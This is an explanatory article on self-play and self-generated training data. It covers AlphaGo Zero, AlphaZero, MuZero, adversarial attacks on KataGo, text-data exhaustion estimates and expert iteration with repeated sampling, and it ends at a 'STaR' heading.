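# Self-play and self-generated data as a substitute for human-built training sets

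## What a training set supplies and which parts a system can make itself

Self-generated training data is material that an AI system produces for its own training, such as records of games it played against itself, solutions it wrote that a checker accepted, or exercises it made up and then attempted. The older and more common practice is to train on a set that people built by writing examples, labelling them or recording what experts did. Large language models still start from text that people wrote, mostly for other purposes. But some systems have learned a lot without human examples. The best-known is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go without using any human games.

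### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training adjusts. In *supervised training*, every example pairs an input with the output a person considers right, and each adjustment brings the network's output closer to that person's. A network trained on ten thousand X-rays, each labeled with a radiologist's diagnosis, will learn to reproduce those diagnoses, including the radiologist's habitual mistakes.

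*Reinforcement learning* (RL) doesn't require anyone to know the right output. It trains a *policy*, the function (usually a neural network) that chooses an action or writes an output in a given situation. A chess policy takes a position and returns a move, and a chatbot is a policy that takes a conversation and returns a reply. The policy makes an attempt and receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes outputs with higher reward more likely. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it doesn't show which of forty moves decided the game. Because the reward carries so little information, RL usually needs many attempts to learn.

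Someone or something has to produce the reward. Often it is a *verifier*, a fixed procedure outside the trained model that determines whether an output is correct. A program that compares a typed number with a textbook's answer key is a verifier. A *sound verifier* never accepts a wrong output, though it may reject a right one. If the key is right, the number-comparing program is a sound verifier of final answers, because it never accepts a wrong number, though it might reject "twenty-two" where the key has "22". Ten test cases for a sorting program are not a sound verifier, because a program can pass all ten and still fail on a list with repeated entries. This is a problem in RL because training makes every rewarded output more likely, including the wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

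A *simulator* is a program that computes what happens when a policy takes an action, such as how a chessboard changes after a move or where a robot arm ends up after its motors turn. An *environment* is a simulator, or other software, with tasks and rewards added so that a policy can train in it. For example, a mock online shop becomes an environment once it has a task, such as buying the cheapest blue kettle, and a check of whether the policy ordered the right one.

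*Self-play* is training on interactions between copies of the same system. The copies may be opponents in a game, or one may write problems for the other to solve. The definition in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also includes interactions with past versions of the system.

A *pretrained model* is a language model trained to predict large amounts of mostly human text, before any reinforcement learning. Given "The capital of France is", it puts a high probability on "Paris". No one labels the data, because the next word of the text serves as the right answer. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief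 science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

### Four parts of one arithmetic exercise

A school workbook might include the question, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50. How many rolls remain?" It might also print a solution (6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 50 = 22) and list 22 in the answer key at the back.

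A training set made of such pages supplies four separate things, and it is easy to miss that they are separate because they usually arrive together:

- **The problems.** Someone thought of the baker, chose numbers that work out, and pitched the difficulty at children who can multiply but might forget to subtract.
- **The worked solutions.** The two lines of arithmetic show a way to get from the question to the answer. When a language model writes such intermediate steps before its final answer, they are called a *reasoning trace*.
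- **The judgement of which solutions are correct.** Here it is the key, which can grade solutions that its author never saw.
- **The general knowledge needed to begin.** The workbook takes for granted a reader who knows English, knows that "each" calls for multiplication here, and knows that sold rolls are gone. None of this is on the page. A language model gets it from pretraining.

A system that has the answer key can make the worked solutions itself. A pretrained model can write twenty attempts at the baker question, a program can discard those that do not end in 22, and the rest can serve as worked solutions for further training. They are not quite as good as the human-written originals, because the program checks only the final answer and not the steps. It would accept an attempt that wrongly multiplies 6 by 12 to get 82 and then wrongly subtracts 50 to get 22.

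If the training set doesn't supply the problems either, the model has to invent its own. This is easy for bare arithmetic, because a program can generate "6 × 12 − 50" and a calculator can supply the answer. If the model turns the sum into a word problem about rolls, the calculator can still confirm that 6 × 12 − 50 is 22, but it can't detect that the story called for division. Someone or something still has to ensure that the answer matches the question.

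General knowledge is the hardest of the four to do without when the task is in words. A network that starts from random numbers will answer the baker question with gibberish and never reach 22, so it will get no reward and have nothing to learn from. This is less of a problem in board games, because random legal moves still end in a win for one player.

Methods for self-generated data differ in which of these parts they remove. Some remove only the worked solutions and still depend on human questions and answer keys. Others generate the questions too, but rely on a program to run or check the answers. Most of the language-model methods also keep the pretrained model. So "trained without human data" can describe very different situations, depending on which of the four parts people still supplied.

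### Why datasets hold up progress

The most obvious reason to look for a substitute for human-built training sets is that they take labour and time, and money does not always shorten the time. A dataset of how patients fare five years after a new operation takes at least five years to collect. Epoch AI points out in *AI in 2030* that the protein-structure program AlphaFold could not have been trained without existing databases of structures that experimenters had determined. Epoch AI expects such specialist data to matter most where collecting it takes special skills or equipment and no other data can replace it. Ordinary text can also be scarce. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government has responded with a plan, running to 2028, to build national datasets for AI.

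RL on checkable problems raises the ratio of generated to human-made data. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made verifiable data and led to trillions of tokens of generated data, or roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads, on average about 0.8 of an English word.) The training still needed human-made data, but a modest team could assemble that much.

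Another worry is that imitation may cap a system at the level of the people it imitates. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent RL researchers, build on this worry in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They describe recent AI as an "era of human data" and predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning predominantly from experience. They write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, 2025).

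The argument that a network cannot surpass its teacher is very strong when there is only one teacher, since a network with zero training error is a copy of that teacher. It is weaker when there are thousands. If ten radiologists make different mistakes, a network trained on all of them can outperform every one of them, because the mistakes partly average out. Still, averaging cannot supply a proof that nobody has found. Self-generated data may also be limited. Epoch AI raises the concern in a footnote that a language model generates data that reflects what it has already learned, and important abilities may lie outside that. If so, training on its own output would not help the model gain those abilities unless something in the loop added information it lacks. A verifier can do this by separating the model's lucky successes from its failures, which the model could not do reliably by itself.

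### How much human text remains

The third reason is that the stock of human text is finite, and people have tried to predict when it will run out. The most commonly cited predictions come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Its first projection, in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), was that language models would use up high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

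Two years later the group pushed the date back. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that it would be fully used between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. The effective stock includes only text good enough to train on, counted more than once to allow for repeated passes.

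*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later rewritten for the new estimate) builds that estimate in steps. Google's index holds roughly 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median, which accounts for the uncertainty in these inputs, is 510 trillion. Between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to use, and training on it repeatedly is worth a factor of perhaps 3 to 5. The low ends of those two ranges give about 150 trillion tokens and the high ends about 1,000 trillion, which covers most of the published interval even with the page count held fixed.

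Errors in this rough estimate of the stock change the date relatively little, because demand grows so fast. In the paper's data, training sets grew about 2.4 times a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that pace, a thirtyfold increase to 300 trillion takes just under four years, which puts the date in 2028. If the stock were three times larger, the date would move by only about fifteen months. The revision of the 2022 estimate illustrates this. The earlier work assumed about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can beat curated books and papers, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm. The estimated stock rose about thirtyfold, and the date moved back four years.

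Assumptions about demand make more difference. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than would be optimal for training alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The 2024 projection moves the date forward to 2027 if they do this by a factor of 5, and to 2025 if they do it by a factor of 100. Epoch AI's publications also differ on growth rates. *AI in 2030* gives a rate of 2.7 times a year for recent general-purpose datasets, while Epoch AI's data page on language models gives 3.7. At the faster rate, the thirtyfold margin would be used up by about the start of 2027.

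No later estimate has replaced the 2024 one. *AI in 2030*, from 2025, keeps the stock between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and projects that training runs could use all of it before 2030. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites 2026 to 2032 as the range for when the stock will run out. It also reports that leading researchers have publicly said the good text is already exhausted. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their largest models. Alibaba did disclose in 2025 that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens.

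The supply of web text will not catch up with the computation used for pretraining. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the text grows about 3% a year while the computation grows fourfold. It is unclear how much this gap will limit training, because text can be reused and training methods can be improved. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, after which the gains fell off quickly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined several changes to the training recipe and estimated that they could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data, though on a toy corpus of 200 million tokens.

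Pretraining has not stalled. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's published measurements that its base models' error in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The unseen text was OpenAI's own code, and the trend alone does not show whether new data, better methods or more computation caused the improvement. The trend is still evidence against the simple claim that a shortage of text would halt progress in 2026.

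Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that model-generated text can fully make up for the depletion of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text. RL, however, can improve a model's capabilities without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining left them about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from RL.

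Reinforcement learning needs problems and a reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result, which helps explain why Villalobos and colleagues named these domains in 2024 as places where synthetic data reliably improved models. How long AI development must wait for datasets therefore varies by domain, depending on whether the human step has really gone and whether training still needs a fixed verifier or simulator that someone had to build.

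## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: game records made by self-play

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are short, but the game has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so no program can work through them all. For years the best Go programs played only about as well as a strong amateur.

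DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat the world's best Go players, learned first from human games. DeepMind trained a policy on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the human player's move (Silver, 2016). On positions it had not seen, the policy was right 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved it with reinforcement learning and used self-play games to train a second network to predict the winner from a given position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

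Self-play was much older. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, started with random network weights and learned only from games against itself. Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that the program reached a strong intermediate level from a plain description of the board, and came close to the best human players once hand-crafted features were added to the input. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, that similar attempts at Go had reached only weak amateur play. Their main new idea was to use a lookahead search inside the training loop to produce the training data.

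### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, (p, v) = f(s). The input s is the current board position, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. The output p, called the policy, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the grid and one for passing. The output v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network's adjustable numbers, together called θ, start out random, so p and v are meaningless at first.

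The program does not play straight from p. It first runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, dates to 2006. The search explores a tree of possible continuations by sampling them, whereas older game programs tried to make sure that they had looked at every move. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree. At every position on the way it follows the move with the highest value of

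Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

N is the number of earlier simulations that took this move, and Q is the average value of the positions they reached. P is the probability the network assigned to the move, the total is the number of visits to all moves from this position, and k is a constant. The second term is large for a move that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the resulting value v in the average Q of every move on the path.

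The search begins by following the network's first guess, then shifts to other moves if the positions further down turn out badly. When the search ends, the program divides the visits to each move by the total to get a new list of move probabilities, called π. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks its move at random, weighted by π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move.

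The same network plays both sides. A game ends when both players pass, when one side resigns, or after 722 moves, and the rules determine the winner. The program then attaches the result z to every position in the game, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position becomes a training example (s, π, z), so a 200-move game gives 200 examples without anyone having to review them.

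Training adjusts θ to make the following *loss* small:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the *cross-entropy*, is the negative of the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability for the move times the logarithm of the network's probability for it. It is smallest when p matches π. The third is a small penalty on large values of θ, which helps prevent the network from memorising its examples.

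The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets for the round after that. *Expert iteration* is the general name for this kind of loop, in which a fast policy learns to imitate the outputs of a slower, stronger procedure.

### One position

Suppose that Black is to move and only three moves are worth considering. The numbers here are invented, with k = 2.

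| Move | Network's probability p | Average value Q after the search | Visits N | New target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 160 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1,400 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.22 | 40 | 0.025 |

Move A captures a stone at once, and the network initially rates it highest, so most of the early simulations go to A. A few moves further on, some of them reach positions in which White has cut off a large black group and v is low. The average for A falls, and the simulations shift to B. By the end, the sum that the search uses to choose a move is about 0.42 for all three moves. A still has 160 visits, despite having the lowest average, because the network rated it so highly at first.

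With these numbers the cross-entropy term is 1.16. It would be 0.44 if p equalled π, so training raises the network's probability for B and lowers it for A. If v was 0.1 and Black won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training also raises v for positions like this one.

A network can improve by consulting itself because the search applies it to later positions, where the consequences of a move are already on the board. It is much easier to judge that a group is dead after White has surrounded it. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. This lets training start from random weights, since v first becomes accurate for positions close to the end, and the search then carries that accuracy back to earlier ones.

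The target π can still be wrong. If the network gives a strong reply almost no probability, the search may never try it in 1,600 simulations. DeepMind reduced this risk by mixing 25% random noise into the network's probabilities for the current move.

### Results, and the comparison with human games

DeepMind's first AlphaGo Zero run took about three days and produced 4.9 million games, at roughly 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

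A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the result on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. Without search, the network always played its most probable move and scored 3,055, close to AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015. The same network scored more than 2,000 points higher with search, so even after 29 million games the policy had learned only part of what the search could find.

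The 100–0 result is weaker evidence against using human data than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same set of self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these gains are a large share of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

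A fairer test kept the network design the same and changed only the data. The researchers trained a second copy on human games from KGS, with the human's move as the target in place of π. This copy chose the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the three-day self-play network and 51.3% for the 40-day one. It also played better at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. The self-play network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a reported error of 0.177 against 0.207.

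A program that plays better than professionals must sometimes choose different moves than they would, and this is the limit on imitation that worried Silver and Sutton. But the test compares imitation alone with self-play alone, so it doesn't rule out that human games would make a good starting point for self-play.

Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing whether starting from human games gives a lasting advantage. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind started it from human games and gave it hand-crafted features. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, but lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The hand-crafted features may have held Master back, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but it is hard to argue from these results that starting from them gave a lasting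 advantage.

Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go, including common corner sequences from professional play. It later dropped some of these sequences for variations that were new to professionals. It learned about "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

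AlphaGo Zero still had several features specific to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed most of them and called the result AlphaZero. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions from each one. AlphaZero doesn't do this, even in Go, because chess lacks these symmetries. It also allows for draws and uses the same settings for every game, except for the amount of random noise, which depends on the game's typical number of legal moves.

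DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program built with extensive human expertise, after four hours of training. In shogi (Japanese chess), it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish. In a longer rematch a year later, it beat Stockfish with 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses, as *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports. It also won other matches in which Stockfish had ten times as much time.

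AlphaZero's training times were short more because of DeepMind's hardware than because it needed little experience. It generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, so the four hours of chess training come to 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. A company can get self-play games sooner by buying more chips, but it has no comparable way to get human game records faster.

AlphaZero's search still needs the rules, because a program has to compute the position that follows each move a simulation tries. MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), replaces this program inside the search with a neural network. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) explain its three parts. One network turns what the system observes, such as a board or a video-game screen, into an internal list of numbers. Another uses that list and a possible action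 to predict the next list and the immediate reward. The third gives p and v for any such list. Together, they let the search look ahead without running the real game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and also set a new best result on Atari video games, for which it was not given the rules. During training it still plays complete games in the actual environment, where the rules decide who has won, and it learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards and results it gets there. But it needs the rules only once for each move it actually makes, whereas AlphaZero also uses them throughout its search, which typically runs 800 simulations per move. This can save a lot of time or money when the environment is slow or expensive to run.

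### What people still supplied

Self-play in Go completely replaces three of the four parts of a training set. The program's own games supply the positions, the search supplies the moves to imitate, and the network can start from random numbers, without general knowledge. The fourth part, the judgement of what is correct, comes from the rules of Go, which people wrote long ago and programmers had to code only once.

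Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, the grid shape of the input, and the symmetries of the board. The rules make a perfect simulator possible. If an average game lasts 200 moves, the three-day run took about 1.6 trillion simulations, and a small error in computing the next position would have affected all of them. Tesauro had already noted in *Temporal difference learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that backgammon's board, legal moves, end of the game and outcome are easy to simulate.

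DeepMind used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a formal version of Go scoring that gives a definite winner for any final position. People usually finish a game by agreeing on which stones are dead and removing them, but programs that pass at random cannot do this. Tromp–Taylor scoring reliably verifies who won the game, but it does not check individual moves.

Go also suits self-play because it has two players and is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A copy of the program is therefore always an opponent of about the right strength, and the games get harder as the program improves. The limit of 722 moves guarantees that every game produces a result. Self-play is less convenient in games with more players or hidden information.

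Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist, treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost no built-in algorithms and no built-in representations or knowledge. AlphaGo Zero's programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules, the symmetries, and *convolution*, a network design that applies the same pattern detector everywhere on the board. Marcus concluded that the program was evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with."

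The symmetries turned out to be dispensable, since the later AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days without using them. Marcus also stressed that the programs could not learn the rules of a new game and needed programmers to supply them. MuZero largely removed that limitation from the search. Marcus expected that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either kind of system had alone. He was partly right, because MuZero has more machinery, combining tree search with a learned model of the game, but much less of it is specific to any one game.

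Marcus would have been "astonished" if a version without convolution, or something that served a similar purpose, had played as well after comparable training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a more general design, instead of a convolutional network. It reached the level of top human players when given a lot of search, but it learned more slowly than a convolutional program and was weaker for the same amount of computation. This fits Marcus's prediction, though newer transformer networks for Go seem to have closed the gap.

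The tree search has been the hardest part to remove. AlphaGo Zero was 2,000 points weaker without it, which supports Marcus, and nothing in the later systems contradicts him here. Marcus also seems right that the programs are inflexible. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, point out that AlphaZero is usually used on the assumption that the environment will not change after training, and they had to modify the algorithm to handle such changes.

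"Tabula rasa" fairly describes the program's data but not the program itself, which relies on a search algorithm and a set of rules written by people. This distinction matters for estimating how long AI must wait for datasets, because a collection of expert games has to grow with the training run, while people have to write the algorithm and rules only once.

### Positions that self-play does not reach

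In theory, self-play should produce a player with no exploitable weaknesses. Idealised versions of it provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Any weakness that is easy to find should come up in the program's own games, and training should then remove it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this does not hold in practice. They trained an opponent, the *adversary*, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training therefore rewarded it only for beating this one player, whether or not it became good at Go.

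The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Human players would have awarded KataGo the territory it had surrounded, but a few hopeless enemy stones remained there, so the territory did not count under Tromp–Taylor scoring. The weakness was in how KataGo handled the formal scoring rule, and the researchers could fix it by forbidding such passes.

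They then trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the ring. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

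The weakness probably comes from the training data. Self-play produces the positions that the program steers into when it plays itself, and two strong players have little reason to build these rings. The network therefore trains on few examples of them, and its v is unreliable there. The search can't make up for this without much more computation, because it uses v to decide where to look. Human records probably wouldn't have filled the gap, though. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had found the weakness before.

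The problem is more than a lack of examples, because adding some did not solve it. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings, and the original attack soon stopped working. But Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues then tested a network from May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this training. A new adversary won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary used a trick that did not involve rings and won 91% of games against a slightly older network at a lower search setting.

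Tseng and colleagues also ran an arms race of nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations, although its training used only about a quarter as much computation as the defence. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defence's computation, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks with little computation harder. The variations that beat KataGo look trivial to people, who can recognise the others once they understand why one ring is in danger, but the network seems to learn each variation almost separately.

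Their transformer program also lost to rings, in 78% of games, which rules out convolution as the cause. They think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that always faces its equal may develop habits that neither side ever exploits, but they cannot rule out a general weakness of deep learning. The published tests stop at May 2024, so it is not known how the newest KataGo networks would do.

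Starting games from different positions can widen the training data. AlphaZero always starts from the opening position, so positions deep in a game get less training. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, that saves positions from past games and searches, then starts new games from them. Go-Exploit learned from fewer games and became stronger than AlphaZero in Connect Four and in Go on a 9 × 9 board. This method helps with positions the program has already encountered, but it may not find those that only a hostile opponent would aim for.

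*GARIP* (2026) tests a change to self-play itself. The method holds the policy close to a running average of its recent versions, to keep it from cycling through strategies as it responds to its latest one. As in the work on KataGo, success is measured by how often a newly trained opponent can beat the frozen policy. The method helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles. But on an 11 × 11 board of Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides, new opponents still won 89% to 96% of games against every method in the comparison. None of those policies used search, and the paper names AlphaZero-style search as the obvious next step.

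## Expert iteration and the first self-generated reasoning traces

AlphaGo Zero's training loop is a form of expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed and named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and tested it on the board game Hex. Their description isn't specific to board games, and five years later other researchers applied the loop to language models.

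### Apprentice and expert

Expert iteration has two players of unequal speed. The *apprentice* is a neural network that picks a move at once, without looking ahead. The *expert* is a tree search that takes far longer and plays better. One round goes like this:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program takes positions from those games.
2. The expert searches from each position and labels it with the share of simulations that went to each move.
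3. A new apprentice trains to predict the labels.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search, where it steers simulations toward promising moves. The result is a stronger expert for the next round.

Ordinary imitation learning ends at step 3, with an apprentice that at best roughly equals its teacher. Step 4 improves the teacher. The search starts from scratch at each position, but the network generalises from the labelled positions to new ones, including those that come up in later searches.

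The search is so much slower than the network that labelling takes up most of the running time. Letting the apprentice play the games saves time and produces positions like those the network will meet when it plays. Anthony and colleagues took only one position from each game, because neighbouring positions are nearly the same and add little. AlphaGo Zero, which used about 100,000 times as much computation for training, chose every move by search and kept every position.

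The gap in performance between the expert search and the apprentice network limits how much the next apprentice can gain in one round. How much of that gain it gets depends on how closely it matches the expert. The network stops improving if the search finds nothing better than the network's first guess, or if the network can't learn to imitate what the search finds.

### The Hex experiment

Anthony and colleagues used a 9 × 9 Hex board, on which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with stones and only one can succeed.

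The researchers' first expert was a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network. They trained an apprentice network on 100,000 of its labels, then on three more batches of the same size. The apprentice then won 87 of 162 games against the search, so it had caught up with its expert through imitation alone. When the researchers added this network to the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games, which gave the apprentice a stronger expert to imitate. The network made the search about half as fast, but this hardly matters, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

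A network trained on the expert's visit shares was about 50 Elo stronger than one trained only on the expert's chosen move, although both predicted that move about equally well. Visit shares penalise the network less for confusing two nearly equal moves, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

The full training run labelled about 8 million positions. The self-taught program then played MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. MoHex uses a hand-made theorem prover to discard provably inferior moves. The self-taught program won 75.3% of games when both sides ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. It also won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the self-taught program's search took.

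MoHex 2.0 was about 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11 × 11 board, but the researchers had no working copy to test. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) reported that a program trained by expert iteration beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273 on a 9 × 9 board. Its expert adjusted a copy of the policy during each search, using the results of its own simulations, rather than building a search tree.

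The 2019 experiment is also good evidence that the quality of the expert matters. The researchers trained another program with a simpler expert, whose simulations did not adapt. When the two searches were tested directly, the adaptive one was only about 65 Elo stronger. But the program trained with the simpler expert lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108, which puts it roughly 335 Elo behind the program trained with the adaptive expert. The adaptive search's modest advantage had compounded over about 2 million games of training.

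### Repeated sampling in place of a search tree

Search trees are hard to build for text. Tree search has to visit the same positions many times, which is practical on a Hex board with 81 cells but not when a language model can choose from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. There are also no rules for scoring a half-finished argument.

The simplest substitute for a human-built training set is to let the model attempt the same problem many times and keep only the attempts that end in the right answer. In the terms of expert iteration, the apprentice is the model answering once, and the expert is the same model with many attempts and an answer key.

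How much stronger this expert is depends on the model's *pass rate* on the problem, the share of its attempts that are correct. If the pass rate is s and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance of at least one correct attempt, known as pass@n, is therefore

pass@n = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With a pass rate of 0.2, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. With a pass rate of 0.001, it is 0.8%.

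| Pass rate | At least one correct in 8 | At least one correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | about 100% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3% |

So the loop teaches the model most about problems that it sometimes solves. The model has little left to gain from a problem with a pass rate of 0.95, and at 0.001 it produces almost no correct solutions to train on. It would need nearly 1,800 attempts at the hardest problem in the table to have the same 83% chance of at least one success.

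The formula applies to one problem at a time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying it to a dataset's average pass rate overestimates the share of problems solved. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average pass rate is 0.2, but eight attempts per problem will produce a correct solution for only 49% of the problems, and no number of attempts will raise that above 50%.

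Still, sampling more attempts per problem can help when there is an answer key, because the key can identify a correct solution even when it is too rare to be the most common answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising with more sampling and eventually passed 95%. Picking the most common answer, which needs no key, stopped improving results at around 100 attempts.

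### STaR

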